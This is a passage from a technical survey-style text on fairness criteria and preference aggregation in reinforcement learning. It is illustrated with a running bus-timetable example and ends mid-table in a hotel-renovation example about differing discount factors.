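Return parity requires |Jᵢ − Jⱼ| ≤ ε for every pair of groups i and j, where ε is the margin. This only rules policies out, so the designer also needs a way to choose among the rest, such as taking the one with the largest total return. Under that rule, a margin of 3 leads to T2, a margin of 1 to T3 and a margin of 0 to T4. Tightening the margin from 1 to 0 lowers the return by 1.5 for day commuters and by 0.5 for night workers.

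Some gaps have a cause that people accept as legitimate. Suppose that under T2 everyone with a short journey gets 8 and everyone with a long journey gets 3, whichever shift they work. If 80% of day commuters but only 20% of night workers have short journeys, the day average is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7 and the night average is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4. Parity among people alike in a legitimate factor requires Jᵢ(f) = Jⱼ(f) for every value f of that factor, where Jᵢ(f) is the return of the members of group i with value f. With journey length as the factor, T2 satisfies this exactly, despite its overall gap of 3. The criterion therefore depends on which factors count as legitimate. If night workers live far out because they cannot afford to live nearer, the city may not want to excuse the gap.

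Counterfactual fairness asks what would have happened to the same person in another group. For someone in group a with characteristics x, it requires

E[G(a) | x, a] = E[G(b) | x, a],

where G(b) is the return that this person would have had as a member of group b. The comparison keeps fixed everything that membership does not influence, and lets everything else change. If night jobs are mostly at a distant airport, a night worker who had worked days would have had a short journey and a return of 8 instead of 3, so T2 fails. If people who already live far out tend to take night jobs, changing shift would change neither the journey nor the return, and T2 passes. The table of returns looks the same in both cases, so nobody can apply this rule without a causal model. The causal test by Deng and colleagues is narrower, because it keeps a person's situation fixed.

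### Protecting the worst-off

A guaranteed floor requires Jᵢ ≥ c for every group, and the designer then picks the policy with the largest total among those that qualify. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) formulate their problem this way in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* and note that each group could have its own floor. The city would run T2 with a floor of 4 and T3 with a floor of 4.2, but no timetable would meet a floor of 5.

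The max-min rule raises the common floor as high as possible by selecting the policy with the largest min(J₁, …, Jₙ), which here is T3. Without a tie-breaker, the rule compares only the worst-off groups. If T3 were unavailable, T2 and T4 would tie because both give the worse-off group 4, even though T2 gives day commuters 3 more. The usual fix is to break ties by comparing the second-worst-off groups, then the third-worst-off, and so on.

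Max-min also doesn't account for group size, so the designer has to decide whether a group's return is a total or an average per person. Eaton and colleagues credit each group with all the reward that arises in its locations, without dividing by the number of people, so a small group can have the lowest return just because it has fewer people.

Generalised Gini welfare keeps the emphasis on the worst-off but counts everyone. It sorts the returns from smallest to largest, J₍₁₎ ≤ J₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ J₍ₙ₎, and selects the policy with the largest

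w₁J₍₁₎ + w₂J₍₂₎ + … + wₙJ₍ₙ₎, where w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0.

Equal weights give the total-reward rule. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two other special cases. A weight of 1 on the worst-off group and 0 on the others gives max-min, and replacing the zeros with a small positive number gives "regularized" max-min, which avoids the tie between T2 and T4. With weights that add up to 1, the city would run T1 if w₁ is below 0.6, T2 if it is between 0.6 and 0.75, and T3 if it is above 0.75. These thresholds are the same as for fixed weights because night workers are never better off than day commuters in this example. If day commuters became the worse-off group, the Gini weights would switch to favour them, while fixed weights would stay the same.

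### Multiplying the returns

Nash welfare is the product J₁ × J₂ × … × Jₙ. Some researchers use its nth root, the geometric mean, which ranks policies in the same order. T2 has the largest product, 28.

Maximising the product amounts to comparing percentage changes. Switching from T2 to T1 would raise day commuters' return by 43% and lower night workers' by 50%, a sum of −7%. Switching from T2 to T3 would lower day commuters' return by 21% and raise night workers' by 12.5%, a sum of −8.5%. When a designer can mix policies freely, the policy with the largest product is the one from which no switch has a positive sum, which is why engineers also call this rule proportional fairness.

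The alpha-fair family links several of these rules. It selects the policy with the largest sum of U(Jᵢ), where

U(J) = J^(1−α) / (1 − α), or log J when α = 1.

Reuel and Ma explain in their survey that α = 0 gives the total, α = 1 gives proportional fairness, and the choice approaches max-min as α grows without limit. In the example, the city would run T1 for α below about 0.38, T2 for α up to about 2.9, and T3 for higher values. It would not run T4 for any value of α.

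*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) uses the same family in a different form, the generalised p-mean, which is the average of Jᵢ^p raised to the power 1/p. Setting p = 1 − α gives the same ranking of policies. The paper warns that small changes in p can sometimes lead to very different policies, and notes that most earlier work took one value as given.

### Levelling down

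Moving from T2 to T4 takes 3 from day commuters and gives night workers nothing. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down. Moving from T2 to T3 also makes day commuters worse off, but night workers gain 0.5, so it is an ordinary trade-off. Moving from T3 to T4 makes both groups worse off.

A designer who wants to protect the worst-off never has to level down. If some policy gives every group the same return e, the smallest return under a max-min policy is at least e, so every group gets at least e. Eaton and colleagues write that every group does better under the max-min policy than under any equal-return policy, which is slightly too strong because the max-min policy may itself give equal returns.

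Levelling down happens in machine learning, though the evidence comes from one-off classification, not reinforcement learning. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap closed because results improved for the disadvantaged group and worsened for the advantaged one. Developers usually report only the gap, which hides the losses. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a computer vision study in which most fairness methods reduced the average detection rate for every group.

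The main philosophical objection is that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. On that view, T4 is in no way better than T3. Strict egalitarians, who value equality for its own sake, reply that T4 is better in one respect, though very few philosophers value only equality. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead recommend floors, which they call minimum rate constraints, so that a system meets its fairness target by improving results for those below the floor.

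### What a defender of parity can answer

Some benefits depend on what other people have. If an employer gives its training places to whoever arrives first, a faster bus for day commuters can hurt night workers even if their own bus has improved too. An advocate of max-min can reply that the table is wrong because it leaves the lost training out of night workers' returns. This reply works when someone can measure the loss. The case for parity is stronger when nobody can, or when the harm lies in being treated as second-class.

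Levelling down can also worsen that harm. Mittelstadt and colleagues recall that Jackson, Mississippi closed its public swimming pools when it was told to desegregate them. Closing the pools made access equal by denying it to Black and white residents alike, and it expressed contempt for the people who had asked to be let in.

A defender of parity may also distrust the rewards. Suppose the simulator overestimates the return of T3 by 1 for both groups, so the true returns are 4.5 and 3.5. The gap is still 1 because the shared error cancels out, but night workers would be better off with T4, so max-min picks the wrong timetable. Parity does not protect against errors that affect only one group. If a survey missed the night workers who had given up on the bus, the group's measured return would be too high, and the two groups would only appear equal under T4.

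The law can supply another reason. An employer whose policy leaves a gap may have to justify the policy against a disparate-impact claim, even if it gives the worse-off group more than any alternative would. But courts have not always objected to levelling down. The US Supreme Court let Jackson's decision stand in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). In 2004, the House of Lords ruled that the British government could not detain only foreign terrorism suspects without trial, and the government responded by extending its powers to British citizens.

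These answers support keeping gaps small more than they support making them vanish. A margin of 1 would let the city run T3.

### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the share of the largest possible total that a rule gives up:

1 − (total under the fair policy) / (largest possible total).

The price of fairness is 1/12, or 8.3%, for T2, 16.7% for T3 and 33.3% for T4. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) calculates how high it can go when a planner can mix policies freely. For two groups with the same best possible return, it is at most (2 − √3)/4, or 6.7%, under Nash welfare and 11.1% under max-min. For nine such groups, the limits are 44% and 64%.

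T2 reduces the total benefit by more than 6.7% because the groups' best cases differ. Day commuters can get 10, but night workers can get no more than 4.5. For this gap, the formula of Cao and colleagues limits the loss to 27.5%. As one group's best case becomes much larger than all the others, the limit for Nash welfare approaches 1 − 1/n for n groups, or half the total for two. These limits are worst cases, and the loss in a real problem may be far smaller.

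The price of fairness also doesn't show which groups gain or lose. Running T2 instead of T1 lowers the city's total return by 8.3% but doubles night workers' return. The total also means little unless the groups' returns are measured in comparable units.

### Four axioms and one rule

Instead of comparing results, a designer can ask which general principles a rule should obey. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, do this for MDPs in which each group has its own reward function. They propose four axioms for any score that ranks policies:

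1. **Pareto optimality.** A policy gets a higher score than any policy that it Pareto-dominates.
2. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality.** The ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio of each group's returns under them. If one policy gives the first group twice as much as the other policy does and the second group a third less, no further facts matter.
3. **Anonymity.** Relabelling the groups changes nothing.
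4. **Continuity.** If policy B scores between A and C, some blend of A and C scores exactly the same as B. The blend is a weighted average of their occupancy measures, because averaging the action probabilities directly might not produce an intermediate return.

Max-min fails Pareto optimality because of ties like the one between T2 and T4. It also fails the ratio axiom. In Mandal and Gan's counterexample, quadrupling one group's rewards leaves every ratio unchanged but reverses the max-min ranking. Generalised Gini welfare satisfies Pareto optimality if all its weights are positive, but it fails the ratio axiom whatever the weights. Both rules satisfy anonymity and continuity, while Nash welfare satisfies all four axioms.

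Their main theorem shows that if every state offers at least four actions, any score that obeys the axioms must be an increasing function of Nash welfare, and so ranks policies in the same order. The proof takes two lists of returns, builds a problem in which one action always yields the first list and another yields the second, and uses the score to rank them. By the ratio axiom, the ranking cannot depend on which actions or other rewards the problem contains. Continuity then allows a numerical function to represent the ranking, and an earlier theorem from economics shows that this function must depend only on the product.

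The proof covers only lists in which every return is positive. If a return is zero, Nash welfare violates the first axiom, since returns of (6, 0) and (5, 0) both have a product of 0. The rule therefore gives the same score to all policies that leave some group with nothing.

The choice of rule depends mostly on the ratio axiom, and there are good reasons to reject that axiom. Cao and colleagues note that in some applications the units are meaningful in themselves, such as years of healthy life or minutes of delay. A planner who can compare an hour lost by one group with an hour lost by another may see no reason to look only at ratios. Many more rules are possible if we require only that multiplying everyone's returns by the same number should not matter. Kim and colleagues cite a result that the p-means are the only scores that satisfy this weaker requirement and several other standard axioms.

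Mandal and Gan also prove that under Nash welfare every group gets at least 1/n of what it would get under max-min. The Nash policy is the one with the largest product, and for any other policy the ratios Jᵢ(other policy) / Jᵢ(Nash policy) sum to at most n over all groups. None of the ratios is negative, so none can exceed n. This holds for every alternative policy, so each group also gets at least 1/n of the most it could get under any policy. In the timetable example, T2 gives day commuters 7 out of a possible 10 and night workers 4 out of a possible 4.5, both well above the guaranteed half.

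The guarantee cannot be improved. For example, one action might give both groups a return of 1, while another gives the first group 0.01 and the second group 100. Max-min always chooses the first action. Nash welfare chooses each action half the time, which gives the groups average returns of 0.505 and 50.5. Compared with max-min, the first group loses almost half its return so that the second can get about fifty times as much. With ten groups, one could lose nearly 90%.

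### How hard is each rule to learn?

A learner that does not know the transition probabilities makes mistakes while learning them. Regret is the total difference, over T episodes, between the score of the best policy and the score of the policy the learner used. Mandal and Gan analyse an algorithm that keeps a range of plausible transition probabilities and, before each episode, plans for the most favourable ones. An episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so no group's return can exceed H. S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

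| Rule | Regret is at most | Some problem forces at least | Highest possible score | Upper bound ÷ highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare | n·Hⁿ⁺¹·S·√(AT) | n·(H/2)ⁿ·√(SAT) | Hⁿ | n·H·S·√(AT) |
| Max-min | H²·S·√(AT) | √(HSAT) | H | H·S·√(AT) |
| Generalised Gini | H²·S·√(AT) | √(HSAT) | H | H·S·√(AT) |

The regret bound for Nash welfare, the product of the groups' returns, grows exponentially with the number of groups, n, because the highest possible product does too. With ten groups and H = 100 steps, that maximum is Hⁿ = 10²⁰. Dividing each rule's regret bound by that rule's highest possible score removes the exponential growth, and the bound for Nash welfare is then only n times as large as the bound for max-min.

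The remaining factor n comes from multiplying the groups' benefits together. If each of ten groups gets 1% less than it should, the product falls by 9.6%. The lower bound does not show exponential difficulty either. In the problem used to prove that bound, the best product is itself about (H/2)ⁿ, so the loss as a share of the best product grows only in proportion to n.

Nash welfare can still be hard to learn. Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024) study it in bandits, decision problems with a single state, in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*. They call the product an "unnatural" objective because of how it scales, and use the geometric mean instead. Earlier algorithms for the product had regret that grew like √T, but Zhang and colleagues prove that regret for the geometric mean of n groups grows like T^((n−1)/n) and that no algorithm can improve on this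 dependence on T. This rate is still √T for two groups but rises to T^0.9 for ten, where halving the average regret per round takes about 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many under √T.

The trouble comes from groups whose returns are close to zero. If nine groups get 1 and the tenth gets 0.001 instead of nothing, the product rises only from 0 to 0.001, but the geometric mean rises from 0 to about 0.5. A learner therefore has to estimate very small returns very accurately. Since a bandit is a simple MDP, an algorithm meant to work for every MDP with unknown rewards faces the same limit. The exponential bound is thus mostly a matter of units, but learning is still slow when a group might end up with almost nothing.

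Max-min has a further advantage if groups care about their total over all episodes instead of each episode separately. Mandal and Gan give a second algorithm for this weaker kind of regret, which removes another factor of H from the bound. Generalised Gini welfare has the same regret bound as max-min in the table, but their algorithm's planning step can take time that grows faster than exponentially with the number of groups.

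### Fair on average or in every run

All the formulas so far use expected returns, which can hide unfairness in individual runs. Suppose a city tosses a coin each year to decide which of two districts gets all its night buses, and a district's return is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. Both districts have an expected return of 0.5, so the geometric mean of their expected returns is also 0.5. But each year one district gets nothing, so the geometric mean of their actual returns is always 0. A timetable that reliably gave each district 0.49 would lower the first mean slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49, but raise the second from 0 to 0.49 every year.

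Fan and colleagues therefore maximise the expected welfare of each run instead of the welfare of expected returns. Kim and colleagues suggest using expected welfare when a single run matters, and the welfare of expected returns when the policy runs many times and its rewards accumulate. Expected welfare would suit an annual budget or a school career, which happens once for the people in it, while the welfare of expected returns would suit a bus service that commuters use hundreds of times a year.

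A policy that is fair in every run is much harder to compute. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare, even if nothing in the environment is random. Their proof shows that the problem includes dividing indivisible items fairly among several people, which was already known to be hard. The best policy may also need memory, because who it should serve next depends on who has done well so far.

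Floors and max-min have a similar problem when an algorithm returns a random mixture of policies. The mixture may meet every floor on average while each policy in it fails some group badly. Eaton and colleagues penalise every shortfall and give no credit for a surplus, so a good result under one policy cannot cancel a bad one under another.

### Which cases favour which rule

Total reward suits cases where the winners can compensate the losers. If the returns were money, the city could run T1 and move 3 from each day commuter to each night worker. Day commuters would then have 7, the same as under T2, and night workers would have 5, more than under any timetable. The argument fails if nobody makes the payment. The total is also reasonable for a long series of small decisions that favour different groups at different times.

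A floor fits a need with a known threshold, such as getting to a dialysis clinic three times a week. Max-min fits urgent needs without a clear threshold, as long as returns are comparable. Mandal and Gan give maternal and child health as an example. Max-min fits badly when the last small gain for the worst-off group requires a large loss for others. For example, it ranks returns of 4.5 and 5.5 above returns of 4.4 and 100. Generalised Gini welfare reverses that ranking unless the worse-off group has about 99.9% of the weight.

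Nash welfare is the natural choice when nobody can compare one group's units of benefit with another's and no group's benefit is at risk of falling close to zero. Parity is most defensible when the gap itself is harmful, as with status or competition for scarce places, and allowing some margin reduces the danger of levelling down. Comparing only people who share some factor makes sense if those who lose out as a result accept that factor as legitimate. Counterfactual fairness needs more causal knowledge than most designers have.

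Officials may still disagree about the rule, so Kim and colleagues compute a portfolio, a short list of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every p from minus infinity to 1. Their algorithm finds the best policy for a very low p, raises p for as long as that policy stays close enough to the best, and then adds another policy to the list.

They tested it with data from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health messages to mothers and has limited staff to phone those who stop listening. Among the policies they had already trained, one achieved at least 92% of the best possible score for every p they checked. Two policies together achieved 98%. In a simulation of disaster relief for twelve kinds of neighbourhood, a single policy reached 71%, and it took four to pass 99%. How much the choice of rule matters therefore depends on the problem.

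Even when a policy scores well across the whole family, the groups can still have reason to care which policy is chosen. T2 achieves at least 89% of the best score for every p, but the alternatives give day commuters returns from 5.5 to 10. Officials comparing such a list need to see each group's return next to the scores.

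## Combining the conflicting preferences of groups

The rules for dividing benefits require each group's returns to be known in comparable units, but preferences rarely come in such units. Suppose the city had surveyed night workers about the four timetables on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10. All their returns would double, even though their preferences hadn't changed. A scale from 10 to 20 would instead add 10 to each return.

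| The city picks the timetable with | Original numbers | Night workers' returns doubled | Night workers' returns plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | T1 | T2 | T1 |
| Largest smaller return (max-min) | T3 | T2 | T1 |
| Largest product (Nash welfare) | T2 | T2 | T1 |
| Smallest gap | T4 | T2 | T1 |

Doubling one group's returns doubles every product, so it cannot change the Nash choice. Adding a constant to them can, because Nash welfare compares percentage changes, which depend on where zero is. Moving from T1 to T2 raises night workers' original return by 100%, from 2 to 4, but raises the shifted return by only 17%, from 12 to 14. Using the total requires the groups' returns to share a unit but not a zero, while max-min and parity require both. If one group's numbers are always lower, max-min serves only that group, as it does the day commuters in the last column. *MPO* (2025),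 a paper on training language models for several objectives, calls normalising rewards "particularly crucial" under max-min.

### Why behaviour does not reveal the scale

A designer can use inverse reinforcement learning to look for a reward function that would make people's observed behaviour optimal, but this cannot determine the right numbers. Alamdari and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward function by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the same policies optimal. For example, night workers whose returns are 2, 4, 4.5 and 4 behave exactly like those whose returns are 4, 8, 9 and 8, so no amount of observation can distinguish them.

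Researchers therefore fix the numbers by convention. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several conventions, such as giving one chosen action a reward of zero in every state, or making the rewards in each state average to zero. These work well for predicting one group's behaviour, but they don't show that one group's unit of reward equals another's.

Even the choice of how to rescale people's preference weights can shift influence between them. In their work on heart transplants, Zilberstein and colleagues rescale each person's weights on outcomes in two ways, so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1. With two outcomes, someone who cares about only one has weights of 1 and 0 under both conventions, while someone who cares about both equally has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 under the first and 0.71 and 0.71 under the second. Both conventions describe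 the same preferences, but if a designer averages weights across people, the person who cares about both outcomes has 41% more influence under the second.

### What normalising to the range 0 to 1 assumes

A common remedy is to rescale each group's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Adding up the rescaled scores is called relative utilitarianism. Day commuters then score the four timetables 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and night workers score them 0, 0.8, 1 and 0.8. T2 has the largest total, the largest product and the highest minimum score. Changing either group's original units or zero point no longer affects these results.

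Normalising the scores assumes that the difference between the worst and best outcomes matters equally to both groups. If day commuters lose ten minutes under the worst timetable and night workers lose their jobs, the assumption is false, and the normalised scores do not show the difference.

The scores also depend on which options set the ends of the scale. Suppose a planner adds T5, which runs no night buses and gives day commuters 9 and night workers 0. Both groups prefer T1 to T5, but adding T5 stretches the night workers' scale, which shrinks the difference between their scores for T1 and T2. The totals become 1.44 for T1 and 1.39 for T2, so the city switches to T1.

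Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, distinguish between scaling each person's preferences against only the available options and scaling them against every possible alternative. In their example, option x gives four kindergarten children 1,001 toys each, while a fifth dies of an illness. Option y gives the four 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. If only x and y set the scale, each child's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so x wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes alternatives in which each of the four dies, the extra toy adds almost nothing to their scores, and y wins.

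The wider scale gives the sensible answer here, but someone has to decide which alternatives count as possible. A planner helps day commuters by including a timetable with no night buses, or night workers by including one with no day buses.

People's preferences alone do not determine which unit to use when adding up their utilities, so the designer has to make an ethical or practical choice. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) define utilities as comparable when the same change in the world adds one unit to everybody's utility. For preferences over lotteries with money prizes, they show that several familiar rules add up comparable utilities and differ only in the change that counts as one unit. In relative utilitarianism, the unit is a fixed shift of probability from the worst prize to the best. Nash welfare multiplies utilities, which is equivalent to adding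 their logarithms, so its unit is a fixed percentage increase in how far a lottery is above the worst prize.

### Voting over timetables

Voting avoids units by using only the order in which each group ranks the options. Under the Borda rule, the lowest of four options gets 0 points from a voter, the next gets 1, and so on up to 3. If each group has one vote and tied options share their points, the city gets this result:

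| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day commuters | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Night workers | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.5 |

T3 wins with 4 points, and doubling or shifting either group's returns would not change that. But if the city removes T4, the other three timetables tie with 2 points each. T4 could never have won, since T2 and T3 both Pareto-dominate it, but including it gave T3 2 extra points because both groups ranked T4 below T3. T2 gained only 1.5 points and T1 only 1, because night workers ranked T4 level with T2 and above T1.

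### What Arrow's theorem rules out

This kind of trouble is unavoidable. Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn any combination of individual rankings into one collective ranking. The alternatives can be election candidates or whole states of society, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains, and here they are policies. With three or more alternatives, Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

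- The collective ranking is complete and consistent: if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z.
- If everybody prefers x to y, x ranks above y.
- Preferences about alternatives that are not available make no difference.
- No single voter always gets their way.

Peitler and Schlag point out that the theorem also has an unstated condition, that removing an alternative leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. Recounting the Borda points after dropping T4 breaks this condition. If the city keeps the old points, T3 still wins, but the result then depends on a timetable the city cannot run. Pairwise majority voting avoids both problems but can produce a cycle. If three groups rank three policies x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, two groups prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x.

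Peitler and Schlag cite several proofs that the impossibility holds even when we know how strongly each group feels, if those strengths can't be compared between groups. This is consistent with Mandal and Gan's theorem, in which Nash welfare met every axiom, because their axioms let the ranking depend on ratios of returns. Those ratios are meaningful only if a return of zero is meaningful for each group.

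In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) think the most promising way out is to use richer information, including comparisons between people. Other economists accept some dependence on irrelevant alternatives. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), independence is the only one of its axioms that relative utilitarianism has to violate. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, Baccelli (2023) argues that the claim that comparisons are necessary is false when read narrowly but right when suitably revised. The toy example supports him, since the rule uses no comparisons but gives the sensible answer only because dying is about equally bad for every child.

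A designer therefore has to give up one of the conditions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recommends stating which one, since most systems that pool preferences leave the choice implicit.

### Ranking policies by volume

A group could rank a city's four timetables, but it could not rank every possible policy one by one. With 243 states and six actions, there are 6²⁴³ ways to assign one action to each state, and infinitely many more policies that choose actions at random. Alamdari and colleagues avoid this problem by treating occupancy measures as the alternatives.

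An occupancy measure is a list of numbers, one for each pair of state and action, so it is a point in space. The numbers cannot be negative, they add up to 1, and the time a policy spends in each state must match how often it arrives there. These conditions are linear, so the possible points form a solid with flat faces, called a polytope. A group's return is also a linear function of the point, so the policies that give the group less than a certain return all lie on one side of a flat cut through the polytope.

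The rank of a policy for a group is the share of the polytope's volume made up of policies the group likes less. It equals the chance that the group would like a randomly drawn policy less. Changing the group's units or zero point doesn't change which policies it likes less, so the rank stays the same.

For example, suppose the city may run different timetables on different days. There is only one state, and a policy is the share of days given to each timetable. All the possible mixes form a tetrahedron with one timetable at each corner. The ranks of the unmixed timetables are:

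| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day commuters | 100% | 67% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Night workers | 0% | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Alamdari and colleagues use such ranks to adapt four ways of making a collective choice.

**The proportional veto core** gives each coalition of voters power to reject policies in proportion to its share of the votes. A coalition with a share s can block a policy if all its members prefer the same set of other policies and that set fills more than 1 − s of the volume. For example, three groups out of five can block a policy if they all prefer the same set filling more than 40% of the volume. To find a policy that nobody can block, the algorithm has each of the n groups in turn remove its least favourite part of what remains. Each part is slightly less than 1/n of the original volume, so some policies are always left. In the city, each group can veto half the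 volume. Among the undominated mixes, this leaves T2 alone, T2 with T1 replacing it on up to about one day in seven, or T2 with T3 replacing it on up to about three days in ten.

**Quantile fairness** requires a policy that every group finds at least as good as some share q of all policies. However many groups there are, some policy always achieves a q of at least 1/e, or about 37%. The proof uses the polytope's centre of gravity, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The centre is a poor choice of policy, since it ignores what the groups want. In the city, it would mean running each timetable a quarter of the time. The max-quantile rule therefore searches for the largest q that some policy can achieve. For each value it tries, it calculates the return that each group would need and checks whether any policy meets all these requirements. Under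 this rule, the city would run T2 on about 96% of days and T1 on the rest, and each group prefers this mix to 71% of all mixes.

**Approval voting** selects the policy that the most groups approve, where a group approves a policy if the policy's rank for that group is at least α. For α up to 1/e, there is always a policy that every group approves. In the city, both groups can approve the same mix only if α is 71% or less.

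**The Borda rule** selects the policy with the largest sum of ranks. Among all mixes of the timetables, the winner uses T2 on about 94% of days and T3 on the rest. Among only the four unmixed timetables, the winner is T3, so the result depends on which alternatives are included.

Max-quantile policies are fairly easy to compute, because each check is a linear program, a standard type of problem with fast solvers. Approval is harder, and Alamdari and colleagues prove that finding the winner is NP-hard when α is above 7/8. At α = 1, a group approves only its very best policies, and the problem includes, as a special case, finding the largest set of points in a network with no two connected. Each point is a group, and two groups are connected if they require different actions in the same state. It is not known whether Borda is equally hard, but any policy with quantile q achieves at least a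 share q of the best possible Borda score, since each group contributes at least q out of a maximum of 1.

### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated inspector who can visit at most one of five warehouses at a time. An unvisited warehouse can go from normal to risky to having an incident. In one scenario, five simulated people each care about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten care about random subsets of the warehouses. Each person loses reward for incidents at the warehouses they care about. The scale of these losses varies at random, by a factor of up to 40 in the ten-person scenario. The Gini index below measures inequality, with 0 for perfect equality, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of returns. Both use returns normalised to the range 0 to 1 and averaged over ten random cases.

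| Rule | Gini, five people | Nash, five people | Gini, ten people | Nash, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Max-min | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

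With five people, maximising total reward almost ignored one of them. Max-quantile gave the most equal results in both scenarios, though with ten people it had lower Nash welfare than Borda count or approval voting.

The comparison gives the rank-based rules an advantage, because total reward and max-min used raw returns, whose scales were random, while the scores used normalised returns. The experiment therefore shows how much harm mismatched scales can do, but not that ranking by volume is better than normalising each person's returns and then applying max-min, which would also have removed the random scales and is much simpler to compute.

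### Is volume a neutral count?

Ranking by volume treats equal volumes as equal numbers of alternatives. A good test of this is the Borda rule from voting theory, which is known to be sensitive to near-duplicate options. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how this problem arises with language models, which can produce many paraphrases of one answer.

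Suppose the city can run only T1, which day commuters prefer, or T3, which night workers prefer. The mixes form a line, and the max-quantile rule gives each timetable half the days. Now a planner adds a copy of T1 in which every bus leaves a minute later and both groups get the same returns as under T1. The mixes now form a triangle. If T3 runs on a share x of days, night workers rank the mix above 1 − (1 − x)² of the alternatives and day commuters rank it above (1 − x)². These two fractions are equal when x is about 0.29, so the two versions of T1 together run on 71% of days. Ten versions of T1 would together run on 93% of days.

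Volume therefore fails the test. With the copies, mixes that suit day commuters take up more of the polytope's volume, so day commuters need more days of T1 to reach the same rank. The veto core gives the same 71%. Borda can't choose between mixes, because the ranks of two directly opposed groups add up to 1 for every mix.

A designer can merge exact copies of an action, but has to judge whether to merge near-copies. For example, the Chicago bus agent chose holding times in steps of 30 seconds. Steps of 10 seconds would give it three times as many ways to hold a bus and still only one way to let it go, which would help any group that benefits from holding.

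Volume also depends on how the designer describes the alternatives. Drawing action probabilities at random generally gives a different spread of policies from drawing occupancy measures at random. Similarly, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that spreading rewards evenly over a cube can favour some policies over others.

A policy can also rank high for a group while giving it little benefit. Suppose there are 100 actions and a group benefits from only one of them. A policy that takes this action 4.5% of the time ranks above 99% of all policies for that group, although the group gets less than a twentieth of the benefit it could. The rank is high because random policies spread their time over many actions, so most of them take any particular action very rarely.

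Normalising to the range 0 to 1 passes the copying test because a copy changes nobody's best or worst option, but it failed when the planner added T5. Users of either method should therefore check whether the chosen policy changes when they merge similar actions or remove options that nobody wants.

### One vote per group or one per person

So far each group has had one vote. If each rider has one vote instead, the Borda result depends on the groups' sizes. T3 wins if day commuters make up less than 60% of riders, and T1 wins if they make up more. At exactly 60%, T1, T2 and T3 tie.

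Giving each person one vote treats individuals equally but lets a large group outvote a small one every time. If each group gets one vote instead, the small group is protected, but each of its members has more influence than a member of the large group. For example, if the groups have 1,000 and 99,000 members, each member of the small group has 99 times as much influence.

Voting by group also gives power to whoever defines the groups. If officials list day commuters as two groups, north and south, day commuters cast two of the three votes and T1 wins. Splitting night workers into cleaners and nurses would give night workers the extra vote instead.

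The veto core has the same problem, since a coalition's power grows with its share of the voters. The max-quantile rule avoids it by requiring a minimum rank for every voter, so adding a voter with the same preferences as an existing one changes nothing. But if the voters are individuals, one person with unusual preferences constrains the policy as much as 50,000 people who agree with each other.

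A designer can also maximise a weighted sum of people's welfare while keeping each person or group above a floor, as Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) do in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They prove that this is the same as maximising a different weighted sum, with extra weight only on those who would otherwise fall below their floor. A large majority then decides most questions but cannot push a small group below its floor. Both the sum and the floors require comparable units of welfare, or at least a decision about where each group's floor is.

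### Groups that discount the future differently

So far all groups have shared one discount factor, the weight on later rewards. Groups with different discount factors can disagree about a policy even when they have the same reward function. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best common policy may then need memory.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. Renovating it would cost each of them $1 million in one year, in which they would earn nothing, and would then bring each of them $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. With factor λ, the value of renovating after k years is

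(3 − 4λᵏ + 7λᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − λ).

| Renovate | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
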